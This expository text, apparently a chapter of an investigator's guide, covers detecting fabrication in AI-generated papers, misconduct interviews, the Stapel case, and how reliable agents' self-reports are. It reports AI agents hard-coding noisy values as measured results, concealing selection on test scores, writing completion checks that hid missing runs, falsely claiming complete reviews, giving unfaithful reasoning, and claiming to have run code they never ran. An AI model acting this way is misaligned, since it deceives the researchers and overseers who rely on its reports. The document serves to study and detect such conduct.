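The number checker does not read code, so it cannot detect a program that saves an invented value. *FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, describes a tool that does read code. Its coding agent extracts each numerical result and figure label from a paper and looks for contradictions with the code and any stored logs. If reading is not enough, the agent runs the experiment. It then gives each claim one of six verdicts: verified, unverifiable because the code is missing, unverifiable because the evidence is insufficient, or fabrication in the data, the experiment or the result.

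"Fabrication" has a broader meaning here than in Part 93. It covers any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, whatever the cause. A wrongly programmed formula counts, although a misconduct inquiry could find it to be an honest error.

Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 papers from three automated research systems and Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems were the primary authors. The tool verified 50.0% of 6,978 claims, could not verify 28.8% and labelled 21.2% as fabrications. In most of the fabrications, the experiment's code did something other than what the paper described. At least one fabrication appeared in 59.3% of the accepted conference papers and 81.5% of the rejected ones. The AI reviewers, which mainly compared parts of the text with one another, missed more than 85% of the fabrications that FabScore detected.

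One conference paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, which it defined as the share of attempts that reached the goal. Reading the code immediately showed that it produced this number by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85, without measuring success. If the script had saved its output under a clear name, Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker could still have certified the number, because the paper and the file would have agreed.

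Simulated or hard-coded values of this kind accounted for 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, or about 7.5% of all claims. In *Into the Unknown*, checks for hard-coded values failed only 1% of the time, but that is a share of criteria, not of claims. The systems also differ in age. Many of the papers in FabScore's sample came from systems of 2024 and 2025, and the tool labelled only 0.4% of claims as fabrications for FARS, the one system from 2026.

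Human experts reviewed the 144 fabrications that FabScore detected in 30 papers and confirmed 142, a precision of 98.6%. They did not search for fabrications it had missed, but Chen and colleagues also ran a version with a different coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, on the same papers. That version detected 337 fabrications, of which the experts confirmed 270. Unless the two versions divided the papers into claims very differently, the first missed at least 128 fabrications, so the overall rate of 21.2% could be too low.

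### Recording the evidence while writing

All these methods reconstruct a link that the agent could have recorded when it wrote the number. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that records the link at that point. Its standard, called a chain of evidence, requires each number to trace to a recorded output, each method description to the code, each citation to a real publication that supports the cited claim, and each conclusion to the claims it rests on.

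ScientistOne first writes a plain summary of its research in which every factual claim is tagged with its source, such as a line in a log. An ordinary program checks that each source exists and that the reported score equals the score of the best run. A language model then checks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and the system removes any claims it cannot support.

The system writes the paper only after this. It checks every claim again at the end, since rewording a sentence can introduce new errors, and then deletes the tags. The published paper therefore looks like any other, and an investigator would need the working files to see the links.

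Meng and colleagues compared 15 papers from ScientistOne with 15 from each of four other systems. All the papers addressed computing problems that came with an official scoring program. The team ran each system's code through that program and checked whether the resulting score matched the one in the paper.

| Check | ScientistOne | Other systems |
|---|---|---|
| Reported score confirmed | 12 of 12 papers | As few as 42% of papers |
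| Method matches code | 14 of 15 papers | 20% to 80% of papers |
| Invented references | 0 of 337 | Up to 21% |

These results suggest that recording evidence during the work helps, but the same team designed the system and the test. The methods check was also lenient: it counted a mismatch only if the paper described a fundamentally different algorithm, so it would not have caught a false claim about the number of training passes. The score check covered only each paper's main score, so it would have missed the invented experiments in the Jr. AI Scientist papers, which were in the supporting analyses.

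As a simpler measure, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that developers have values inserted into papers directly from result files rather than retyped by the agent. They expect this to remove most misattribution. An agent could still link a sentence to the wrong value, but an investigator could follow the link to see where the number came from.

### Unsound experiments and missing runs

A number can be fully traceable to a run even if the experiment was bad, for example because it tested a classifier on its training images. The checker also identifies evidence by file type, so it cannot distinguish a value that a program calculated from one that the agent typed into a results file.

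Selection is a different problem, because every reported number may be genuine. Luo and colleagues tested how the two systems they studied choose which experiment to pursue or report. They gave each system five candidates, ranked from best to worst on all their scores, and then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

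Researchers keep test data for a final measurement because choosing the best version of a method by its test score makes the result too optimistic. Suppose that thirty versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and that chance moves each measured score by about one percentage point. The best of the thirty would score about 72% on average. An investigator could trace that 72% to a real run with sound code and still be misled about the method. The other 29 results would reveal the selection, if the agent had kept them.

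Result files can also look complete when planned experiments are missing. In *Into the Unknown*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included only one of the settings. The agent then wrote a program to check that the work was finished, using the launch program's list of runs instead of the plan. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. An investigator would have found the gap only by comparing the results with the plan.

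## Interviewing the accused researcher and colleagues

A committee has to interview the people who did the work because files alone seldom establish who changed a value or why. People forget, protect themselves and sometimes lie, so an interview is most useful when it produces details the committee can check.

### What questioning adds to the records

Readers can rarely tell from a paper with six authors who prepared the samples, who typed in the numbers and who drew the graphs. The committee needs to find out because it must identify in its report anyone who committed misconduct. Colleagues can also describe work for which no records survive. A technician may remember that the first two batches failed and that somebody threw the readings away. She may also mention an old backup drive in a cupboard, which the institution must then secure.

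Interviews also help with honest error. Suppose a paper shows the same microscope image twice, labelled as two different treatments, and the author explains that she picked the wrong file because the names differ by one digit. The committee can use her explanation to look for the image she meant to include. If it exists, dates from the right week and shows what the paper claims, her explanation becomes much more plausible.

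### The American rules

In section 93.310(g) of the American rule, the Department of Health and Human Services requires the institution to interview every respondent, every complainant and any other available person who is reasonably likely to know something relevant to the investigation. This includes witnesses whom the respondent names, so a committee cannot hear only from people who support the accusation. If someone declines, the Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Interviews* (2026) suggests keeping a record of the request and the reply.

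The institution must record and transcribe these interviews. Committees often rely heavily on the transcripts to decide cases, and the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reads them when it reviews the decision. An interviewer who only took notes would leave out whatever seemed unimportant at the time.

The department had also proposed transcribing earlier interviews, but commenters objected that this could discourage people from reporting misconduct and would burden institutions. An institution may therefore have no transcript of a witness's first account, which is often the freshest. ORI recommends that officials at least take notes during or soon after such conversations, and suggests sending the notes to the interviewee to confirm.

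Interviewers must number every exhibit they show and refer to it by that number. Otherwise a transcript may contain an answer such as "that band came from the other gel", which someone who was not in the room cannot interpret. ORI recommends one numbered list for the whole proceeding, so that Exhibit 14 is the same image in every interview.

Interviewees must have the chance to correct their transcripts. A transcriber may hear "fifteen" instead of "fifty" or miss the name of a chemical. According to the Office of Research Integrity, the interviewee should correct only such transcription errors and should not add, change or delete a statement. A witness who later realises that she gave the wrong year could send the committee a separate note, so that readers could see both versions.

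The respondent must not attend the witnesses' interviews. A doctoral student may be unwilling to describe a supervisor's conduct while the supervisor is listening, and a guilty respondent could adjust his account to fit what he heard. But he cannot answer evidence he has never seen, so the institution must give him the interview transcripts. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Respondents* (2026) lists providing the transcripts among an institution's duties to each respondent.

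An institution may redact a transcript to hide a witness's identity from the respondent, but it must disclose the name to ORI if the office reviews the case. Redaction offers limited protection in a small laboratory. If only one person ever used an instrument, a description of how it worked will identify the witness.

ORI also discourages leading or accusatory questions. Asking "You removed those participants because they spoiled the result, didn't you?" encourages the researcher to deny it and reveals what the committee suspects. If the interviewer instead asks "How did you decide which participants to leave out?", the researcher has to state a rule, which the committee can then apply to the data.

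### Whom to interview first

ORI suggests it can be best to interview the complainant first, then the witnesses and finally the respondent. The committee then knows more when it meets the respondent and is less likely to need a second interview. If three colleagues have independently described how the group stored its samples, the committee can notice if the respondent's account differs and ask about it immediately.

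Interviewing colleagues first also gives the respondent less opportunity to influence them. After his own interview, he knows which figures interest the committee and could suggest to a student what she should remember. Before it, he usually knows the general allegation, because the institution must notify him in writing by the time the inquiry begins, but he may not know which details matter.

This order has two drawbacks. Each colleague interviewed learns that someone is under suspicion, and an innocent respondent, if asked first, might have cleared up the matter in ten minutes by producing a file. If a simple explanation seems likely, the institution can speak to the respondent during the preliminary inquiry and save detailed questions for the investigation.

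Section 93.310(g) sets no date for handing over the witness transcripts. If the respondent reads them before his own interview, he can prepare a better answer, whether he is honest or not. The committee could hear his unprompted account first, then supply the transcripts and let him respond. Withholding them until the case is nearly over would be unfair, since he may need time to find records that contradict a witness.

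### The Stapel case

Diederik Stapel was a well-known social psychologist and a dean at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. In late August 2011, three young researchers told the head of his department that they suspected him of falsifying data. Tilburg set up a committee under the psycholinguist Willem Levelt. The universities of Groningen and Amsterdam, where Stapel had worked before, set up their own under Ed Noort and Pieter Drenth, respectively.

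The Levelt committee's *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit* (2011), with contributions from the other two committees, describes how the inquiries began. The Levelt committee collected Stapel's publications from 2007 onwards and the datasets, questionnaires, hypotheses and emails. The Noort committee asked all 35 of his co-authors from 2000 to 2006 how they had run the experiments and obtained, entered and analysed the data. It used their answers and each person's position in the author lists to decide whom to interview. By the end of October, the Levelt and Noort committees had spoken to 65 people between them.

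The interviews revealed a common pattern. Stapel and a junior colleague would spend weeks designing an experiment. The colleague prepared the questionnaires, pictures and sweets to reward the participants, and often a table of the results they expected. In many cases they loaded everything into Stapel's car so that he could take it to a school. A few weeks later he supplied a data file in which most of the predictions had come true, although no school had taken part.

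Stapel's partners had seen genuine preparation and a finished dataset, but nothing in between. When several doctoral students asked to run or watch an experiment, he told them that their time was better spent on analysis and that the schools would deal only with him. When others asked for the completed questionnaires, he said that the schools had already entered the answers into a computer and that nobody had room to store the paper.

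The published articles hid this gap. Students wrote that "we" had collected the data at schools, which is normal wording for joint work. The academics who examined their theses did not realise that Stapel had often given them the data. Asking each author who had visited the school would have exposed the problem, but the examiners had no particular reason to ask.

The Levelt committee credits the whistleblowers, who were junior researchers, with discovering several oddities in Stapel's data. Sorting a dataset could reveal two identical columns, apparently because Stapel had copied and pasted scores. Supposedly independent replications had exactly the same averages and standard deviations. Two traits that always rose together in other research moved in opposite directions in his data, although each had the predicted effect on the outcome.

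The three young researchers who reported him in August had gathered details for months. Three others had raised doubts earlier, and two professors had thought some of his data looked too good to be true, but nobody followed up.

Junior researchers had reasons to stay silent. Those who questioned Stapel too closely risked losing his collaboration or raising doubts about their suitability for a doctoral post. One researcher who kept asking for raw data got into a heated dispute with Stapel, who suggested that the researcher was doubting Stapel's ability and experience. Tilburg's confidential adviser on integrity was the rector, one of the most powerful people in the university, although national rules excluded university board members from the role.

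Witnesses' dependence on the respondent can also affect interviews. A student may still need a reference from him, and a postdoctoral researcher may be paid from his grant. Part 93 requires institutions to protect witnesses from retaliation, but a committee cannot guarantee that the respondent will write a good reference five years later. Junior witnesses may also be hiding their own part in the misconduct, so their accounts need checking too, even when they are the most vulnerable people in the case.

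The Noort committee used its interviews to sort the doctoral theses that Stapel had supervised at Groningen. It had no concerns about six, because Stapel had been supervisor only in name or the student had controlled all the data from start to finish. It had doubts about seven others, partly over how the students had obtained some of their data and whether they had kept control of it. Such questioning is useful because a thesis based on false data may look exactly like one based on real data until somebody establishes who held the file at each step.

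The interviews also revealed the habits of the field. *Some statistical dirty laundry (2013)*, a blog post about the final report, quotes a passage in which interviewees defended poor methods by saying "that is what I have learned in practice". Under Part 93, such an answer could be evidence of the speaker's state of mind, since they may not have known the method was wrong. It would be weaker evidence that the method was accepted practice, because one laboratory's habits are not necessarily those of the research community.

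### Stapel's own account

Stapel never gave the Levelt committee an interview. It invited him, but he replied that he was unable to attend. He did provide a list marking which of his journal articles from 1994 to mid-2011 used falsified data. When the committee sent a second list, mainly of book chapters and conference papers, he said he was physically and mentally incapable of responding.

The committees did not treat Stapel's list as complete. The Levelt committee wrote that it needed further research to identify every affected publication, and the Noort committee planned to have statisticians assess its suspicions. They could not check the data from Stapel's time in Amsterdam, which had been destroyed in line with the Dutch code of conduct. Real studies of first-year students had taken place in Amsterdam, and the committee there could not prove that the data in his own doctoral thesis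 were fraudulent.

The Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees published their final joint report, *Flawed science* (2012), in November of that year. They had examined all 137 of Stapel's publications and found fraud in 55, Levelt (2013) wrote in a letter to *The Psychologist*. He counted another 10 papers with serious evidence of fraud, while the University of Groningen (2012) gives 11. Keeping these papers separate was sensible because the evidence for fraud in them was weaker. Ten doctoral theses were also affected.

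Stapel's refusal to be interviewed adds little to this evidence. He cited his health, and he also had a legal reason to refuse. The interim report recommended that Tilburg ask prosecutors to consider charges of forgery or fraud, and a lawyer might well advise even an innocent client to say little in that situation. A committee should give silence less weight when the respondent may be prosecuted. Similarly, a carefully worded statement may reflect a lawyer's caution more than the client's guilt.

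### Recognising a lie

Research gives little support to committee members who believe they can tell when a respondent is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids, whether others were lying. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies.

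These figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If other evidence had put the probability of misconduct at 20%, an interviewer's impression that the respondent was lying should raise it only to about 23%. Bond and DePaulo also found that people seem more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, whether or not they are lying, and a respondent whose career is at stake has that motivation. Hesitation or a lack of eye contact is poor evidence against anyone, particularly someone speaking a second language.

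A better method is to ask for an account before revealing the evidence. Suppose a booking log shows that nobody used the microscope on the day a respondent supposedly took his images. If the committee starts by showing him the log, he can say he used another microscope or wrote down the wrong date. If it first asks where, when and with whom he took the images, he has to commit to an account. A liar may describe using the microscope that the log covers, while an honest researcher may mention the other microscope unprompted.

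Maria Hartwig and colleagues (2006) tested this approach in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*. They had 82 police trainees each question a volunteer about a staged theft that some of the volunteers had committed. All the trainees had evidence, but only half had learned how to use it strategically. That half judged guilt or innocence correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 56% for the others. Guilty volunteers contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them.

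If the trained interviewers were equally good at recognising liars and truthful people, their judgement that someone was lying had a likelihood ratio of 85/15, or about 5.7. That would raise a 20% suspicion to 59%, whereas the same judgement from the untrained interviewers would raise it to 24%.

Later work supports the method, though the first result may have been unusually strong. Timothy Luke and colleagues (2016) trained experienced American law enforcement officers in the technique and found an accuracy of about 65%, against 43% for officers without the training. A committee that relied on judgements with 65% accuracy would still often be wrong. A contradiction between the interviewee's account and an exhibit is better evidence than the interviewer's opinion, because others can compare the transcript with the exhibit.

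Misconduct committees should expect a smaller advantage than the police trainees had. The volunteers did not know what evidence the interviewer held, but a respondent has received written allegations and the inquiry report, and may have copies of his notebooks. The committee can still ask open questions before showing each exhibit. It should not pretend that evidence does not exist, because that would be unfair and could later undermine the finding.

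A contradiction can also come from faded memory. An allegation may concern work from six years ago, and few people can remember which afternoon they used a microscope back then. They may describe what they usually did and believe they remember doing it that day. The interviewer should ask how the person knows, then show the record and ask again. Seeing a notebook page can revive a real memory, but it can also persuade a witness that she remembers whatever is on it. If both answers are in the transcript, a reader can see what changed.

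Agreement between witnesses also needs care, because colleagues who have discussed the case every day may give the same mistaken account. Agreement on an unusual detail is stronger evidence when it comes from two people who left the laboratory years ago and have had no contact since.

### Why a confession does not end a case

An institution that wants to close a case because the respondent has confessed must first notify the Office of Research Integrity (ORI). Section 93.317 requires a written admission, signed by the respondent, that specifies the fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, identifies the affected research records and meets every element of a misconduct finding. According to ORI's *Guidance on Admissions* (2025), the respondent must therefore also state his or her state of mind and acknowledge a significant departure from accepted practice. An apology such as "I am sorry about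 the problems with the 2021 paper" would not be enough.

ORI recommends that respondents write the statement themselves, although the institution can explain what it must contain. ORI also advises them to describe how they committed the misconduct, for example by cropping an image or relabeling an old one. This description is probably the most useful part for a committee, which can repeat the steps on the original image and check whether they produce the published figure.

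The statement should not refer to honest error or to mitigating factors such as poor training. Respondents can raise honest error in their comments on the inquiry and investigation reports, which keeps the admission clear. A committee should read those comments alongside the admission, because someone who signs a full admission but describes an accident elsewhere may not have understood what they signed.

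The institution must provide its own statement explaining how it determined that the admission covered the full scope of the misconduct and how it confirmed the respondent's culpability. Checking the scope guards against partial confessions. A researcher caught with one altered figure may admit to it quickly, hoping that nobody will examine the other papers. The committee should therefore also check work that the respondent says is sound. The Office of Research Integrity warns officials not to let an early admission limit an inquiry or investigation.

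The second requirement matters because a confession can be false. A student may take the blame for a supervisor who controls her funding, or a respondent may sign after months of pressure because he wants the proceeding to end. If the files show that someone else made the change while the person confessing was abroad, the signed confession should not outweigh the files.

Stapel's admissions would not have met these requirements. His list identified journal articles but left out the chapters and conference papers. In a letter responding to the interim report, he expressed regret for his "mistakes" and denied that he had acted out of self-interest, but did not describe what he had done to any particular dataset. Given such statements, ORI could approve closing the case with conditions, tell the institution to finish its investigation, or order it to fill gaps in the record.

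## How credible an agent's account of its own work is

A committee should check a researcher's confession against the files before relying on it, and the same applies to anything an AI research agent writes about its own work. Agents produce four kinds of self-report. An agent writes a final report or paper when it finishes, and many models write reasoning text (a chain of thought) before they act or answer. An investigator can question an agent afterwards, and OpenAI has trained a model to follow its answer with a confession that lists any instructions it broke.

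Researchers have checked these accounts against different kinds of evidence, such as the files an agent opened or the activity inside the model, so the error rates below can't be ranked against one another.

### The final report

A model writes its final report from its context, the text that the software gives it at that moment. The context may include the whole session log, or only a summary of it if the log has grown too long.

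*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately agents describe the extent of their work. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a folder of files. In one scenario it vets a collection of mathematical proofs, and in another it decides whether a payments service is ready to release. Three more involve a software team's backlog, a billing service and the configuration of a computer network. The files fit within every model's context limit, so an agent could have read them all. The agent is asked to explain how it scoped its review and is given no reason to hide anything.

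The session log shows which text reached the agent. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent saw even one line that appeared in no other file. This test is lenient, since one such line from each file is enough to pass. An LLM judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of touched files.

Twelve models completed 1,140 runs between them, with these results:

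| Outcome | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. Together they made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, ranging from 59% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only false claims would have made some models look more honest than they were. Grok-4.6, for example, falsely claimed a complete review in 10% of its incomplete runs, but in another 66% it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

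These figures limit how much a claim of completeness can be worth. If every agent that touched all the files said so, there would be 775 claims of a complete review, and 366 of them, or 47%, would be true. Someone who knew only that 32% of the runs were complete should therefore raise that probability to at most 47% after reading such a claim.

Each scenario contained one to four planted defects. The agents reported 83% of the defects whose evidence they had read but only 2% of the others. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77%, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial.

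In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required or prohibited subagents, which are additional agents that the main agent can assign work to. Requiring subagents increased the number of files touched, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. An investigator may need the subagents' logs too, because the agent that wrote the report may not have seen the evidence for it.

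The 80% figure does not apply to agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they did most of the design work while testing Claude Opus.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and compared each with the log that preceded it. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and three or more in 57. In OverclaimBench, 55% of all runs were misleading, though only about which files the agent had reviewed.

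Yang and colleagues tested a detection program on 2,356 of the individual claims, and the program's published error rates imply that about a fifth of them were unfaithful. A report can therefore be mostly accurate and still contain a misleading claim.

The team also classified 339 false or unsupported claims from a separate set of conversations. In 69% of these claims, the agent overstated its success, often after doing real work. One agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was for the previous version, and the new one had not yet started. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported that it was done. An investigator who confirmed only that the tests had passed would have missed the misplaced upload.

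A language model can do much of this checking if it has the log and is told which kinds of error to look for. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks for the kinds of error they had found. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they asked the same model only to find any unfaithful claims, it caught 60%, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

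A final report can also be better than the work behind it. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analyses in which the evidence sometimes does not justify going on. In those cases, agents were correct 17% of the time when scored on their calculations alone, but 50% of the time when judged by experts who did not know which agent had written each report. The experts found that agents had acted on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of the cases (uncertainty range 31% to 61%). In some, an agent had run an invalid calculation but did not rely on it in the report. A faulty calculation in the log is therefore a reason to check the paper's conclusions, but it does not prove that they are wrong.

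Training may help explain the false claims. Developers reward a model when a grader approves its work, but a grader who sees only a convincing summary cannot tell whether the model did the work. Smyth and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed such graders for false claims that an earlier model, o3, made about its actions. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, so any benefit from this training did not carry over well to long reviews.

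### Undisclosed selection in InnovationEval

In InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, agents have to invent a new technique for training AI models. In the first version, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, agents had to match the improvement from a recent human-written paper that they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved at most 15% of that improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

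Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their logs showed that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task did not allow.

Picking the best model separately for each dataset inflates the results more than picking one model for all of them. Suppose an agent trains ten models identically and tests them on five datasets, and chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point. If the agent picks the model with the best average, that average will be about 0.7 points too high. If it picks the best score on each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high, and probably no single model will have achieved it.

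This case is unusual because the logs show that the agents in InnovationEval wrote about the selection during the work and then largely left it out of their reports. OverclaimBench can show that a report is wrong, but not whether the model recognised the error. A person who read the InnovationEval logs and published the results without disclosing the selection could not easily claim ignorance. The case against someone who read only the final report would be much weaker.

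### The chain of thought

Like a good notebook entry, a chain of thought dates from the work itself, but it may omit the real reason for an action.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with a hint in the prompt. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and another placed the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

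Researchers trained models in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases in most of the settings.

If a model's reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use it. Suppose a model mentions a hint 25% of the time when it uses one, and never when it does not. Silence is then 75% as likely when the model used the hint as when it did not, so an investigator who started at a 50% probability of use should lower it only to 43%. A mention would be much stronger evidence of use, because a model is unlikely to describe a hint that played no part in its answer.

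METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reached a more encouraging result in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argued that simple hints are a poor test because a model can use one without writing anything down. METR instead used complex hints that models could use only by working through several steps. The models almost always wrote out enough of the steps to reveal that they had used the hint.

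The two results are compatible. A model needs to write out a long calculation to do it, but a professor's opinion can sway the model without being mentioned. A research agent's plan to run thirty experiments and report the best would probably appear in its reasoning. Copying a value from the wrong column might not, since it takes one step and the agent may not have noticed the mistake.

An agent's reasoning can also differ from what it does next. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, cite a report by the AI company Cohere on the model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. During a cybersecurity task, the model's reasoning described answering without any tools, but the model then tried to upload material to an outside server. The tool calls in the log are a better record of what the model did than its reasoning is.

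Some companies provide only a summary of a model's reasoning, and another program may have written that summary. Others provide nothing. Xiao and colleagues count only the original reasoning text as direct evidence of what the model concluded. They also advise developers not to train models to produce harmless-looking reasoning, because a model might learn to hide its reasons while behaving the same way.

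Even a complete and relevant record of an agent's thinking can contain mistakes about the science. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined existing logs from agents that were trying to train a language model faster or design better computer hardware, and compared the agents' judgments of their own experiments with the logged results.

| Agent's verdict on an experiment | Beat the run's best result so far: faster training | Beat the run's best result so far: hardware design |
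|---|---|---|
| An improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% |

Some agents may have compared their results with the starting point instead of the best result so far, which would make these verdicts less wrong than they look. In the hardware task, though, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to set a new best than experiments they gave no verdict on. In the training task, later experiments built on 91% of the supposed improvements. If an agent repeated such a verdict in its paper, the claim would be false even though it matched the agent's notes.

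### Answers to later questions

An agent questioned about finished work has no memory of it beyond its context. If the software has removed the relevant text, the agent can answer only from its general knowledge and the question.

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research laboratory Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one case it claimed to have run code on a MacBook Pro outside the chat. When a user asked for a random prime number, o3 gave a number that was not prime and described the program it had supposedly used to find and test it. When the user pointed out the mistake, o3 attributed it to a copying error and did not disclose that no program had run.

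Transluce suggested several possible causes, including the fact that the software discarded o3's chain of thought after each answer. When a user asked how the model had produced a number, the model no longer had access to the reasoning behind it. It described what a programmer would probably have done instead of replying that it did not know.

A model can also give a wrong explanation of something it has just done. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, another determined from the 6 and the 9 that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When asked for its method, the model described adding 6 and 9 to make 15 and carrying the 1, which is a correct method taught in schools but not the one the tracing found.

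Other studies have found that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic artificially activated the pattern for a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and it rarely reported a thought when the researchers had not added one. Its positive answers were therefore much more informative than its negative ones.

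In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical questions, then trained different models to predict the same responses. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on examples of Llama's behaviour, was correct 31.8% of the time. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks, such as writing a story. Neither this study nor Lindsey's tested whether a model can report on an experiment from last week. The internal activity from that experiment no longer exists, so the agent would have to rely on the log like anyone else.

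An agent's later answers are more useful when it rechecks the files. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent said it had fixed a database, but the user restarted the server and reported the same errors. The agent then reread its code and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. Another agent reported that four new items raised a to-do list from 6 to 14. When the user questioned the total, the agent listed the files again and corrected it to 10. Both explanations were easy to check because the agents pointed to something in the files.

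These conversations do not show how often agents admit their mistakes, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had done so. An admission can also be wrong, since language models tend to agree with users and an agent may accept a false accusation. The initial collection included 395 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected, and for 56 of them the records could not establish what had happened. An investigator should find the error in the files before relying on an agent's admission, as with a human's. The wording of the questions also matters, and the next section deals with it.

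### Trained confessions

OpenAI has tried to make admissions more reliable by training a model to produce them. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues apply the method to a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model first answers a request as usual. It then receives a request for a confession, in which it must list the instructions it was supposed to follow, assess whether it followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about. An LLM judge grades the confession for honesty and completeness.

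The reward for the confession is separate from the reward for the original answer. Suppose a model cheats on a programming test, fools the grader and earns 1 point, and an honest confession is worth half a point. If confessing cancelled the first reward, the model would earn 1 point by hiding the cheating and only half a point by admitting it, so training would favour concealment. With separate rewards, the model keeps its point either way and earns another half a point by confessing.

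The confession's grade, in turn, does not affect the training of the original answer, so the model has no incentive to write answers that are easy to confess to. The method makes cheating easier to find but does not discourage it.

Joglekar and colleagues tested the model on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure is a percentage of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so the share of violations that went unconfessed was higher. For example, if the model had broken an instruction in 20% of its answers, it would have concealed or overlooked 22% of its violations (4.4 out of every 20).

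Many of the failures seemed to occur because the model had not detected that it had broken an instruction. In research, many false statements are also mistakes that the agent has not detected. For example, an agent that confuses two files and attributes a number to the wrong run cannot confess the error if it has not noticed it. Confessions should work better for deliberate shortcuts, such as skipping a required experiment.

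The evaluation also tested a model that had been through this training, so its error rate does not apply to a different agent that an investigator asks to confess. A researcher who runs a suitably trained agent could have it write a confession at the end of every project and save it in the session log. An investigator could then use any admissions to decide which files to check, but should not clear the project just because the confession admits nothing.

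### Three causes of a false account

A false statement can have several causes. The agent may have lost the information it needed, for instance because the software shortened the log. It may have filled a gap with a plausible account. Or it may have had access to the correct result and reported something else.

Xiao and colleagues propose a precise test for the last of these, which they call an honesty bug. They compare the model's judgment at the time it made a claim with the claim itself. For a statement p, such as "all five experiments finished":

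honesty bug = 1 if F = 1 and S(j, p) ≠ S(y, p) for some statement p; otherwise 0

F is 1 if the task required accurate reporting, which it would in research but not in a game that involves bluffing. S(j, p) is 1 if the model judged the statement p true and 0 if it judged p false. S(y, p) is 1 if the model wrote that p was true and 0 if it wrote that p was false. Suppose the model notes in its reasoning just before the report that the fifth experiment crashed, but writes in the report that all five finished. Then S(j, p) = 0 and S(y, p) = 1, so there is an honesty bug. If the model wrongly believed that all five had finished, both values are 1 and there is no honesty bug, even though the report is just as false.

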